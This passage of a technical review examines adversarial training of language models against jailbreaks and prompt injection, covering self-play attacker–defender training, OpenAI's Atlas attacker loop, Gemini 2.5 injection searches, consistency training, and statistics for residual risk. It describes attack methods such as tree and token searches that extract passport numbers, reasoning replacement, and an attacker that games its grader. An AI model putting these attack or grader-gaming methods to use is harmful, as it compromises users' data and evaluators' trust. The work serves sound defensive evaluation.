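The full method gave the least protection of the four, but it did the most to prevent over-refusal of disguised harmless requests. In this experiment, an attacker that kept learning made the defender better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it did not lower the attack success rate. In OpenAI's comparison, such an attacker produced the most robust defender, though that comparison tested prompt injection and used different models. The two studies give mixed support to the claim that a learning attacker improves robustness.

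*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safety Self-Play, which puts both roles back into one model. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the reported success rates of six jailbreak methods averaged 2.0% when one model played both roles and 6.2% without the shared model. This result conflicts with Wen and colleagues' case for separate models, but the two studies used different rewards and tests, so they don't settle which design is better.

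Safety Self-Play also replays old failures, which neither Self-RedTeam nor MAGIC appears to do. A judge scores each reply from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The defender's reward is (5 − score)/4, and the attacker's is (score − 1)/4. When the defender earns too little, the attack goes into a pool for later practice. When the attacker earns too little, its goal goes into another pool. The program chooses which items to replay by giving each one a priority:

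$$\text{priority}_i=(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}}$$

The first term raises the priority of items with a low reward *r̄ᵢ*, and the second raises the priority of items that the program has rarely replayed. Here *nᵢ* is the number of replays, *N* is the size of the pool and *c* sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the pool holds 100 attacks and *c* is 0.5. An attack with a reward of 0.25 and eight earlier replays has a priority of 1.11. An attack with a reward of 0.5 and no replays has a priority of 1.57, so it comes first even though the defender handles it better.

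Without replay, the average success rate of the six jailbreaks on Qwen2.5 7B was 5.1% instead of 2.0%. Some caution is necessary because the paper gives two success rates, 5.1% and 10.1%, for the same attack on another model, Vicuna 7B. The trained Qwen model also refused about 25% of the harmless requests in an over-refusal test, but Wang and colleagues don't report the rate for the original model. Qwen's score on the MMLU exam fell from 79.5% to 72.6%.

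### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

By December 2025, OpenAI was using a trained attacker to strengthen the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser. The attacker writes a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the attack, usually several times, before submitting a final version. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so its attacker has an advantage over outside attackers.

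When OpenAI retrains the agent, it prioritizes attacks that currently work. Its engineers also use the records to improve monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. They can add techniques they have seen real attackers use. The automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, including some that led the agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps.

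OpenAI's post gives no attack success rates, no results on held-out attacks and no over-refusal figures. The company also released the retrained model together with stronger safeguards, so a lower overall success rate would not have shown how much the retraining contributed.

In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security says that automated testing can catch obvious failures but does not change the underlying dynamic. He wants clearer limits on what the agents may do and whose instructions they should follow. Retraining may still be useful, and such limits could reduce the damage from attacks that the automated attacker never finds.

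### How self-play can go wrong

A falling attack success rate may mean that the defender has improved or that training has gone wrong. For example, the attacker may have settled on a single style, as in OpenAI's early runs. Giving it varied starting points may not help. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, it turned even unrelated requests into variants of a disinformation campaign. A team can detect this loss of variety by tracking the share of attacks that use the most common strategy.

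The attacker may also learn to exploit the grader. In one OpenAI task, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Such an attack earns a reward without revealing a weakness that matters. Wallace and colleagues call this a common trick, and one of their six benchmarks for direct injection consists of similar edge cases. A better score on that benchmark could be partly due to the defender learning what the grader accepts.

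To detect this, people can read a sample of the successful attacks, and a second judge can score the results again. Self-RedTeam still showed improvements when judges outside its training scored the replies. MAGIC's results are harder to interpret. With the judge that had also supplied the training rewards, the success rate of one set of disguised requests fell from 36.5% to 2.3%. When GPT-4o judged a different set of attacks, the strongest still worked 54.7% of the time, down from 75.0%. The judge may not explain the gap, since the attacks also differed, but a team should check such a difference before trusting the lower figure.

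A defender that refuses everything can also look robust. Harmless requests in the training data help prevent this, but they may not be enough. When Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B without private reasoning, the model answered only 53% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 94% when it could reason first. If attack success and helpfulness fall together, the cause may be blanket refusal.

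The attacker and defender can also cycle through the same strategies. For example, the defender may learn to resist forged documents but lose its resistance to plain commands, so the attacker returns to plain commands. Each new defender can seem to beat its current opponent while an old attack starts to work again. To check for this, the team can save copies of both models throughout training and test every saved attacker against every saved defender. If an early attacker succeeds 40% of the time against the first defender, 5% against the second and 30% against the third, the third has lost some of its protection. In OpenAI's version of this test, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every saved defender, which suggests that the attacker was not forgetting.

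Safety Self-Play might miss such a relapse because it removes an attack from its pool once the defender handles it well enough. A team that wants to prevent cycles should keep some of these attacks and retest the defender on them.

The attacker can also stop improving. In MAGIC, it improved early on but later struggled to find stronger attacks, which Wen and colleagues interpret as the game approaching an equilibrium. The attacker may instead have stopped learning because of how MAGIC scores attacks. Each attack is scored against the average reward of its group, so if all the attacks in a group fail in the same way, they have equal rewards and the attacker learns nothing from them. Training a fresh attacker against the finished defender would help distinguish the two explanations.

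### Why the attacker cannot also be the test

A held-out suite must not influence training, but a co-trained attacker writes the training data. The defender is therefore likely to share the attacker's blind spots. If the attacker never tries encoded text, the defender never learns to resist it. The same attacker probably won't try encoded text in the final test either, even if it writes new prompts, so the defender gets a good score despite the weakness.

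GPT-5.6's results show how misleading such a test could be. The model resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but only slightly more than half of the attacks on the hardest test of withheld attacks and tasks. The two tests cover different kinds of injection, so the attacker's role in training doesn't explain the whole gap, but the higher figure alone would still understate the remaining risk. The test on the competition's scenarios is better because its scenarios and goals were new, although GPT-Red still wrote the attacks.

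The problem may be worse when one model is both attacker and defender. In Self-RedTeam and Safety Self-Play, the two roles share parameters, so they may share gaps in knowledge that an outside attacker could exploit.

After retraining, a developer can still run the co-trained attacker to find weaknesses to fix. If all its attacks fail, the defender may only have learned to resist that attacker, so the final test also needs attacks from people or search programs that played no part in the training.

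## Testing the retrained model on attacks it has not seen

After retraining, the team runs three sets of attacks against both the old and new models. The training attacks show whether the retraining worked at all. Static attacks held out from retraining show how far the protection extends beyond the training data. Adaptive attacks, which testers optimise against the model they are testing, show what an attacker could still find after the fix.

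Suppose the hypothetical company with the email assistant gets these results, measured as the share of attempts that succeed:

| Attacks | Old model | Retrained model | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training attacks | 62% | 3% | 95% |
| Held-out static attacks | 55% | 21% | 62% |
| Adaptive attacks | 80% | 58% | 28% |

After retraining, held-out attacks succeed 18 percentage points more often than training attacks, which means that much of the protection is specific to the training data. Adaptive attacks succeed 37 points more often than held-out attacks, so a static test alone would greatly underestimate how often a determined attacker would succeed. The company needs the old model's results to interpret these gaps. If held-out attacks had succeeded only 25% of the time before retraining, a 21% success rate afterwards would mean almost no improvement.

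The two models must also face the same test conditions:

- Both receive the same static prompts, word for word.
- The adaptive search starts afresh against each model, with the same number of queries. Testers score the attacks it finds on conversations that the search did not use.
- The same judge scores every reply, with the same threshold for success.
- Every attack gets the same number of attempts. If an adaptive attacker has 40 tries at each goal, the static attacks get 40 tries too.
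- Both models answer the same harmless requests and carry out the same ordinary tasks, because a model that refuses everything would pass the other tests.

Even then, almost any change to a model can look like a fix when tested on a static suite. Testers tend to keep attacks that worked on the old model, and some of those attacks exploit quirks that a new model may not share. To measure this effect, the company can train a third copy for the same number of updates on harmless examples only. If the held-out attacks succeed 40% of the time against that copy, only the fall from 40% to 21% is evidence that training on attacks helped.

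### Unfamiliar attacks on image classifiers

Early studies mostly tested image classifiers on the kind of attack they had trained on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, introduced ImageNet-UA, a suite of six attacks that they ask developers to keep out of training. One attack warps the image, one alters its compressed JPEG form, and three add fog, snow or patterned noise. The sixth changes pixels subject to a limit on the sum of all the changes. Kang and colleagues ran a 200-step search against each classifier, so the attacks were adaptive as well as unfamiliar.

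They scored each network *M* against each attack *A* at six strengths, ε₁ to ε₆:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack. ATA is the best accuracy that Kang and colleagues reached at that strength by training a network on the same attack. A score of 50 means that *M* is about half as accurate as networks that trained on the attack. Testing at six strengths matters because one of their networks withstood slight warping but failed under stronger warping.

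The table shows the results of allowing larger changes to each pixel during training. The images came from 100 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Largest change per pixel in training (0 to 255 scale) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score on the training attack | Mean score on the six unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
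| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The scores on the training attack and on unfamiliar attacks both rose as the limit increased to 4. Between 4 and 16, the score on the training attack kept rising while the score on unfamiliar attacks fell. A developer who tested only with the training attack would therefore have chosen a network that was worse against unfamiliar attacks.

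Limiting the overall size of the change, instead of the change to each pixel, gave a better mean score of 50.7. Training on both kinds of change took twice as much compute and raised the score only to 50.9. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". That conclusion is somewhat harsh, since the mean score rose from 14.0 to 50.7, but training directly on each of the six attacks gave scores above 80.

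Mixing simple random alterations into the training images, without using any attacks, also raised another network's mean score from 13.2 to 23.2, with no loss of accuracy on unaltered images. Some improvement on unseen attacks can therefore come from changes unrelated to adversarial training, which is another reason to test a control copy.

An unseen attack can also be easier than the attacks used in training. In *Not So Robust After All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023) tested a network trained against changes of limited overall size. Its accuracy stayed at 91% when they limited the sum of the pixel changes to 0.5, but fell to 54% when they allowed a small change to every pixel. The first attack was a weak test because any change whose sum is at most 0.5 also has an overall size of at most 0.5. A network that resists the larger set of changes therefore already resists the smaller one.

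### A bound on the loss from unseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, count an attacker as unforeseen only if the attacker can make every change that training covered and others as well. Let *S* be the set of changes in training and *T* the larger set available to the attacker. *L_S* and *L_T* are the network's average losses under the worst change in each set. The network consists of a feature extractor *h*, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier. Dai and colleagues prove a result that amounts to

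$$L_T-L_S\le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),\qquad V(h,T)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

The variation, *V*, measures how far apart an attacker can push the features of two altered versions of the same image. The constant σ limits how much the final classifier's output can change for a given change in the features, and ρ limits how much the loss can change for a given change in that output.

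The bound holds because the worst altered image in *T* and the worst one in *S* both belong to *T*, so their features differ by no more than the maximum inside the brackets. The classifier multiplies that difference by at most σ, and the loss multiplies the result by at most ρ. Averaging over all images gives the bound. If the variation is 0.3, σ is 2 and ρ is 1, the unseen attacks can raise the loss by at most 0.6.

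Nobody can measure the variation under *T* without knowing *T*, so Dai and colleagues look for a rule that limits it using only the variation under *S*. They prove that such a rule exists for some linear feature extractors and pixel changes of limited size. It doesn't exist in general. If training used only unaltered images, for example, the variation under *S* would be zero for every network and carry no information about attacks.

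The theory suggests penalising variation under the known attacks during training, in the hope that variation under unknown ones falls too. Dai and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a network trained on changes of up to 8 per pixel. They then let the attacker choose among larger pixel changes, larger overall changes, warping and recolouring. The penalty raised accuracy against the best of these attacks from 2.5% to 12.6%. Accuracy under the training attack rose only from 47.5% to 48.8%, so a test with familiar attacks would have missed most of the benefit. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%.

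Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be quite loose, and they do not know whether the rule for linear extractors holds for neural networks. Applying the bound to a language model would also require a list of everything an attacker might write. The theory can help developers design the training, but they still need to test the retrained model.

### Google's tests of Gemini 2.5

The Gemini study tests whether protection learned with one set of tools extends to others. Shi and colleagues built the training data in three steps:

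1. They generated varied conversations in which the assistant used tools for email, documents and other tasks. The conversations contained different kinds of private information that an attacker might want.
2. They ran three automated searches for injections that worked, then gave the results to a fourth program as examples. It wrote many thousands of further successful injections in different styles and settings.
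3. To get a safe reply to each injection, they added a warning to the prompt and ran the model again. They kept the replies in which the attack failed, then used a classifier to discard any that did not carry out the user's request.

Step 3 keeps the training replies close to what the model would normally write, which reduces the risk that training makes it worse at other tasks. Shi and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which did not need these replies.

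In tree search, a language model writes and revises injections, and the program keeps those whose effect comes closest to the tool call the attacker wants. In actor-critic search, one model proposes an injection and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability of that tool call. Token search adds random tokens to the message and keeps those that raise that probability.

Shi and colleagues used different tools, conversations and private details for training and testing. For each test, they searched for a single message that would extract the passport number from as many of 500 new conversations as possible. The table gives the success rate of the best message from each search and, in brackets, the number of queries needed to find it.

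| Tool | Search | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | Tree | 99.8% (2,700) | 53.6% (2,160) |
| Email (in training) | Actor-critic | 66.2% (540) | 40.8% (1,560) |
| Email (in training) | Token | 74.8% (12,519) | 4.2% (12,519) |
| Calendar (not in training) | Tree | 100% (4,320) | 94.6% (2,160) |
| Calendar (not in training) | Actor-critic | 96.8% (16,740) | 59.6% (12,480) |
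| Calendar (not in training) | Token | 98.6% (125,188) | 0% (none succeeded) |

The success rate fell by 46 percentage points for email but only 5 for the calendar when measured by the most effective search, which is the one an attacker would choose. The average fall is about 47 points for both tools, so it hides this difference and makes the protection appear to have carried over completely.

Tree search took no more queries to find its best message for Gemini 2.5 than for Gemini 2.0. Finding a highly successful message for Gemini 2.0 had cost less than $10, so the retraining probably did not make this attack expensive. These counts exclude any queries made after the best message appeared, so the full searches may have used more.

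The result on the static test looked much better, falling from 92% to 18%. The test's 1,799 prompts involved five tools that were not in the retraining data and three kinds of private information: passport numbers, social security numbers and password-reset tokens.

Adapting the attack explains only part of the gap between 18% and 94.6%. The 18% is an average over many old injections, several tools and three kinds of information, while the 94.6% is for the single best message, one tool and passport numbers only. Some of the old injections might also have failed on any new model. Testing them on a copy of Gemini 2.5 without the adversarial training would have shown how many, but the study reports no such control.

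Adding a warning to the prompt not to reveal the user's private information protected the calendar far more than retraining did. The warning reduced the success rate of tree search from 94.6% to 6.2% on Gemini 2.5. With the same warning, the rate on Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so the newer model did somewhat better, but most of the combined system's protection came from the warning. The warning may be hard to use in a product, because users sometimes want an assistant to share private details with people they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning fits their simple test scenarios too closely and might do worse against an attack that takes several steps.

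They also caution that training and testing used the same three search algorithms. The test therefore covers new tools, conversations and messages, but not a new way of finding attacks. Shi and colleagues say that adversarial training may give some protection against unknown attacks, but that nobody can quantify how much. A stricter test would have kept one of the three algorithms out of training.

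There is limited evidence that retraining did not harm the model's other abilities. Shi and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people compare answers. This result shows that the model was competitive, but not whether adversarial training lowered its score.

### Static and adaptive tests of consistency training

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, ran static and adaptive tests on five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their method resembles Dai and colleagues' penalty on variation, because it stops an attack from moving the model's internal features. For each plain prompt *p* and attacked version *p′*, it minimises

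$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t}\big\lVert h_{\theta}(p')_{\ell,t}-h_{\theta_0}(p)_{\ell,t}\big\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, at layer ℓ and token position *t*. The original model θ₀ processes the plain prompt, and the model being trained, θ, processes the attacked one. The sum covers only the final tokens that both prompts share, typically about six formatting tokens just before the reply. If the training succeeds, the model starts its reply to a disguised harmful request in nearly the same state as if the request had been made plainly, so it refuses. With a prompt injection, it starts its reply as if the injection were absent.

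Shah and colleagues compared this with Bias-Augmented Consistency Training, which trains the model to answer the attacked prompt with the same reasoning and reply that the original model gave to the plain prompt. The tables below list the first method as activation training and the second as output training. Both methods used the same pairs of prompts.

For jailbreaks, each model trained on about 100 pairs. The static test used prepared jailbreaks for about 100 new harmful goals. For the adaptive test, Shah and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each finished model, with the same training budget for each. The attacker had 40 attempts at each goal, and the goal counted as lost if any attempt succeeded. The same judge scored both tests. Before either kind of training, the static attacks succeeded on 12% to 74% of goals, depending on the model, and the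 adaptive attacks on 88% to 100%. Brackets below show 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the uncertainty from testing a limited number of goals.

| Model | Activation training, static | Activation training, adaptive | Output training, static | Output training, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.5% (1.8–10.8) | 1% (0–6) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 1% (0–6) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 0% (0–4) | 18.4% (12.0–27.2) | 30% (22–40) |
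| Qwen3 1.7B | 2.4% (0.7–7.7) | 14% (8–22) | 51.0% (41.3–60.7) | 36% (27–46) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11.2% (6.4–19.0) | 33% (29–37) | 14.3% (8.7–22.6) | 57% (53–61) |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% (0.2–5.5) | 0% (0–4) | 0.0% (0.0–3.8) | 15.3% (9–24) |

The static test makes the two methods look about equally good for Gemma and Phi-4, whereas the adaptive test clearly favours activation training. (The adaptive intervals for Gemma look too narrow for about 100 goals, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.)

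The adaptive attacker practised on 15 harmful goals and then attacked 85 others. Its success rates on the two groups were:

| Model | Activation training, practised goals | Activation training, new goals | Output training, practised goals | Output training, new goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0% (0–20) | 1% (0–7) | 0% (0–20) | 1% (0–7) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% (0–20) | 0% (0–4) | 20% (7–45) | 31% (22–42) |
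| Qwen3 1.7B | 0% (0–20) | 14% (8–24) | 60% (36–80) | 31% (22–42) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 47% (25–70) | 30% (21–41) | 53% (30–75) | 58% (47–68) |
| Phi-4 | 0% (0–20) | 0% (0–4) | 67% (42–85) | 6% (3–13) |

Against Phi-4 with output training, the attacker succeeded on only 6% of new goals but on 67% of the goals it had practised. A real attacker usually cares about one particular goal and can practise on it, so the higher figure may be closer to the real risk. There were only 15 practised goals, so most of the other differences could be due to chance.

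The results for prompt injection were much worse. The models trained on 500 simple injections. In the adaptive test, the attacker had eight attempts per case to make the reply begin with a fixed word. On Qwen3 8B with activation training, static attacks from the same benchmark succeeded 0.7% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded in 59.3% of cases (interval 49.8–68.1). Extra attempts alone don't explain this difference, since eight independent attempts at 0.7% each would succeed in only about 5% of cases. On Gemma, static attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after activation training and 3.1% after output training, while adaptive attacks succeeded in at least 96% of cases after either kind of training.

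On GPT-OSS, the training method that did better against static attacks did worse against adaptive ones. Static attacks succeeded 39.3% of the time after activation training and 27.6% after output training, while adaptive attacks succeeded 37.0% of the time after activation training and 57.4% after output training. But the model with activation training was less useful under attack. In 39.8% of cases, it completed the user's task without following the injection in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 68.5% after output training.

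An attack success rate can also be low because training damaged the model. On Phi-4, adaptive injections succeeded about 42% of the time after output training and about 50% after activation training. But output training reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary classification tasks from 69.6% to 6.7%.

Shah and colleagues also tried an attack that neither method had trained on. They replaced each model's reasoning with reasoning, taken from the undefended model, that argued for complying with a jailbreak. After activation training, all five models still refused at least 98% of the time, while after output training most lost their protection. Users of a hosted chatbot usually can't replace its reasoning, so this test is most relevant to models that people run themselves. None of the tests covered attackers who use the model's gradients, or agents that use tools.

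### When an adaptive attack does worse than an old one

An adaptive attack can do worse than a static one if its search fails to find anything as good as the old attacks, although in principle the attacker could always replay those. Shi and colleagues saw this when they tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 with the three searches. In each of the 24 combinations, they compared injections found by searching against the undefended model with injections found by a new search against the defended one. The new injections did better in 15 combinations, equally well in one and worse in eight. The table gives five examples from the calendar scenario.

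| Defence | Search | Old injections | New injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking retrieved text as untrusted | Actor-critic | 18.0% | 82.4% |
| Showing the model examples of injections | Tree | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Rewriting the retrieved text | Actor-critic | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Blocking text that looks improbable | Tree | 99.8% | 62.4% |
| Classifier that compares the retrieved text with the reply | Actor-critic | 68.2% | 5.0% |

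Running only the new search against the classifier would have given an attack success rate of 5.0%, even though existing attacks succeeded 68.2% of the time. For the first defence in the table, testing only with old injections would have given a rate of 18.0% instead of 82.4%.

Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model sometimes gives the search poor feedback. A search improves an attack by making small changes and keeping those that bring it closer to success. If a classifier blocks near misses and hopeless attempts alike, the search gets no information about which changes helped. A search on the undefended model gets better feedback, and the attacks it finds may still get past the classifier. Researchers call the equivalent problem in image classifiers gradient obfuscation, and Cai and colleagues' rounding of pixel values may have caused it.

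Shah and colleagues' jailbreak results include a similar case. On Qwen3 1.7B with output training, the static attacks succeeded on 51.0% of goals and the adaptive attacker on 36%. The intervals overlap slightly, so chance may explain part of the difference. But an attacker with 40 adaptive attempts per goal should clearly outperform prepared prompts. This suggests that the attacker's training did not find the model's main weaknesses.

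The attacker's design also matters. For prompt injection, Shah and colleagues first followed an earlier study whose example attacks were meaningless strings of characters, but they had trouble reproducing its results. Injections they wrote by hand in ordinary language succeeded 82% to 88% of the time against the same models, so they gave the attacker examples of that kind instead. If they had kept the original design, the weaker attacker could have made every defence look better.

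Giving every search the same budget makes the comparison between defences fairer, but that budget may be too small to find the weaknesses of a defended model. Shah and colleagues chose the budget for prompt injection by checking when the attacker stopped improving against undefended models, and an attacker may need longer against a defended one.

The team should therefore run both kinds of test and treat the higher success rate as a lower bound on the risk. It can also start the adaptive search from the best static attacks, so that the search has to improve on them. Static tests are also useful because they are easy to repeat and use the same prompts each time, which makes it easier to compare versions of a model. Without adaptive tests, though, a low attack success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive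 attacks that broke 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

### Reading the results together

The three success rates are easier to interpret together than one at a time. The rows below show invented percentages for cases where all three sets of attacks worked well on the old model.

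| Pattern | Training attacks | Held-out static attacks | Adaptive attacks | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised | 3% | 52% | 75% | The model learned to resist its training attacks and little else | Train on more varied attacks and look for shortcuts in the data |
| Partly general | 3% | 12% | 60% | Protection extends to other existing attacks, but a new search still finds weaknesses | Study the new attacks and add safeguards outside the model |
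| Weakness hidden from the search | 3% | 40% | 8% | The search missed attacks that already exist | Start from the static attacks and try a different search |
| Robust to this budget | 3% | 4% | 5% | Neither test found a common weakness | Increase the budget and bring in new attackers |

Gemini 2.5's results on the calendar tool fit the second row. Peng and colleagues' retrained filter blocked familiar versions of an attack strategy better than new variants. This puts it somewhere between the first two rows, but they had no adaptive result to show which one fits. One model can fit different rows for different threats. After activation training, Qwen3 8B fits the last row for jailbreaks, with 0% in both tests, but the second row for prompt injection, where the results were 0.7% and 59.3%.

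The company should therefore fill in the table separately for each tool and type of attack. If new injections succeed 10% of the time through email and 90% through the calendar, the average of 50% is far from the rate for either tool.

A result in the last row needs the most checking, because a weak search would produce the same numbers. The company can run the search with 500, 2,000 and 8,000 queries and compare the success rates. If they are 5%, 11% and 24%, the search has not reached its limit, and the 5% is low mainly because the search stopped early. If the rate stays near 5%, the company can try human testers, or a search algorithm or automated attacker (such as GPT-Red) that was not used to train the model. If these also fail, the company can claim that the model withstood those attackers at the budgets they had.

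## Turning held-out results into an estimate of residual risk

A held-out test gives the success rate of the attacks in the suite. To estimate residual risk, a developer has to generalise from those attacks to others, and must first specify five things. For the hypothetical company's email assistant, they could be:

- the attacker: an outsider who can email the user but cannot see the model's parameters
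- the goal: getting the assistant to forward a private file
- the number of attempts: one email, or 1,000
- the population of attacks: all the prompts that the company could have written in the same way for the same six held-out families
- the judge: a program that checks whether the file was sent

Chouldechova and colleagues put similar details into what they call a probabilistic threat model, made up of an exact criterion for success, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Together these define a probability that the measured success rate estimates.

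### No successes in 600 prompts

Suppose that none of the company's 600 held-out prompts succeeds against the retrained assistant. The true success rate could still be above zero. If each prompt had the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance of no successes in *n* prompts would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

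For 600 prompts, the bound is 0.5%. The approximation 3/*n* is known as the rule of three.

But the 100 prompts in each family share a strategy, so their results are not independent. Most prompts that use forged court orders will fail if the assistant has learned to reject such orders, and many will work if it hasn't. Suppose every attack in one family out of ten succeeds and all other attacks fail. The average success rate is 10%, but six randomly chosen families would include none of the successful ones 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The company would then see 600 failed attacks and report an upper bound of 0.5%, although the true rate was 20 times as high.

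Survey statisticians adjust for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same family. Putting the effective sample size into the first formula gives a rough bound for the company's test.

| Correlation within a family | Effective number of prompts | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
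|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0.5% |
| 0.01 | 302 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

The company can't estimate the correlation from this test because every result was the same. It could use the correlation among attacks on the old model as a guide, though retraining may have changed it.

A claim about new attack families rests on a sample of only six. Let *q* be the chance that a new family succeeds at least once in 100 prompts. If none of the six succeeds, the 95% upper bound on *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or 39%. This bound is weak, and it holds only if future families resemble a random draw from the same source as the six. If the company counts only the four it drew at random, the bound rises to 53%.

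The company would need 29 randomly drawn families with no successes to bring the bound below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. Writing more prompts for the same six families would not lower this bound, but it would reveal attacks that succeed less often. A family that works 1% of the time has a 37% chance of producing no successes in 100 prompts.

Clustering also matters when some attacks succeed. In the earlier invented results, held-out attacks succeeded 21% of the time, which would be 126 of the 600. Treating the prompts as independent gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 24%. But if the six families had success rates of 2%, 5%, 10%, 19%, 40% and 50%, an interval based on the variation between families would run from almost 0% to 42%.

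### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$P_k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With a 0.3% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 26% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 1,000. An assistant this vulnerable would have a 16% chance of passing the 600-prompt test without a failure. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 5%, the company would need to reduce the attacker's success rate to about 0.005% per attempt. Demonstrating that with the rule of three would take about 58,000 independent prompts with no successful attacks.

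The formula can overstate the effect of repeated attempts if it uses a success rate averaged over different goals. Suppose the average is 0.3% because the assistant always fails on 0.3% of goals and never fails on the rest. Then 1,000 attempts at a randomly chosen goal are no more likely to succeed than one attempt. The formula can also understate the risk, because an attacker may learn from each failed attempt.

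Tests of real models show that repeating a request can, by itself, greatly increase the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak. With one response per request, a language-model judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success for half of the requests. In an informal manual check, the share was about 42%.

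In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests, again without jailbreaks. The table compares those results with a single response generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
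|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes also accumulate over 10,000 responses. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if the model never produced anything harmful. Some of the increase in the table could therefore come from the judge. The company should have people check the successes that decide whether a goal counts as lost.

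### Forecasting failures at a larger scale

A company can test hundreds or thousands of prompts, but a released model may receive billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures at larger scales from small tests. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts may both fail to elicit the behaviour on the first try, although one would elicit it once in 1,000 tries and the other once in a billion.

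The forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of every test prompt, either by sampling many responses or by computing how probable the model finds a particular harmful response.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, using the first equation below. *Q*_ψ(*n*) is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *a* and *b* are constants.
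4. Extend the line to a larger *n* and convert the score back to a probability with the second equation.

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b,\qquad Q_p(n)=e^{-e^{-Q_\psi(n)}}$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, is the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper end of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel shape, gives a straight line on this scale.

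Suppose the company tests 1,000 prompts and finds that one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. On the line through these two points, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *p* by 0.75. The forecast elicitation probability is then about 0.56% for the most effective of 10,000 prompts and 2.1% for the most effective of 100,000.

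Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

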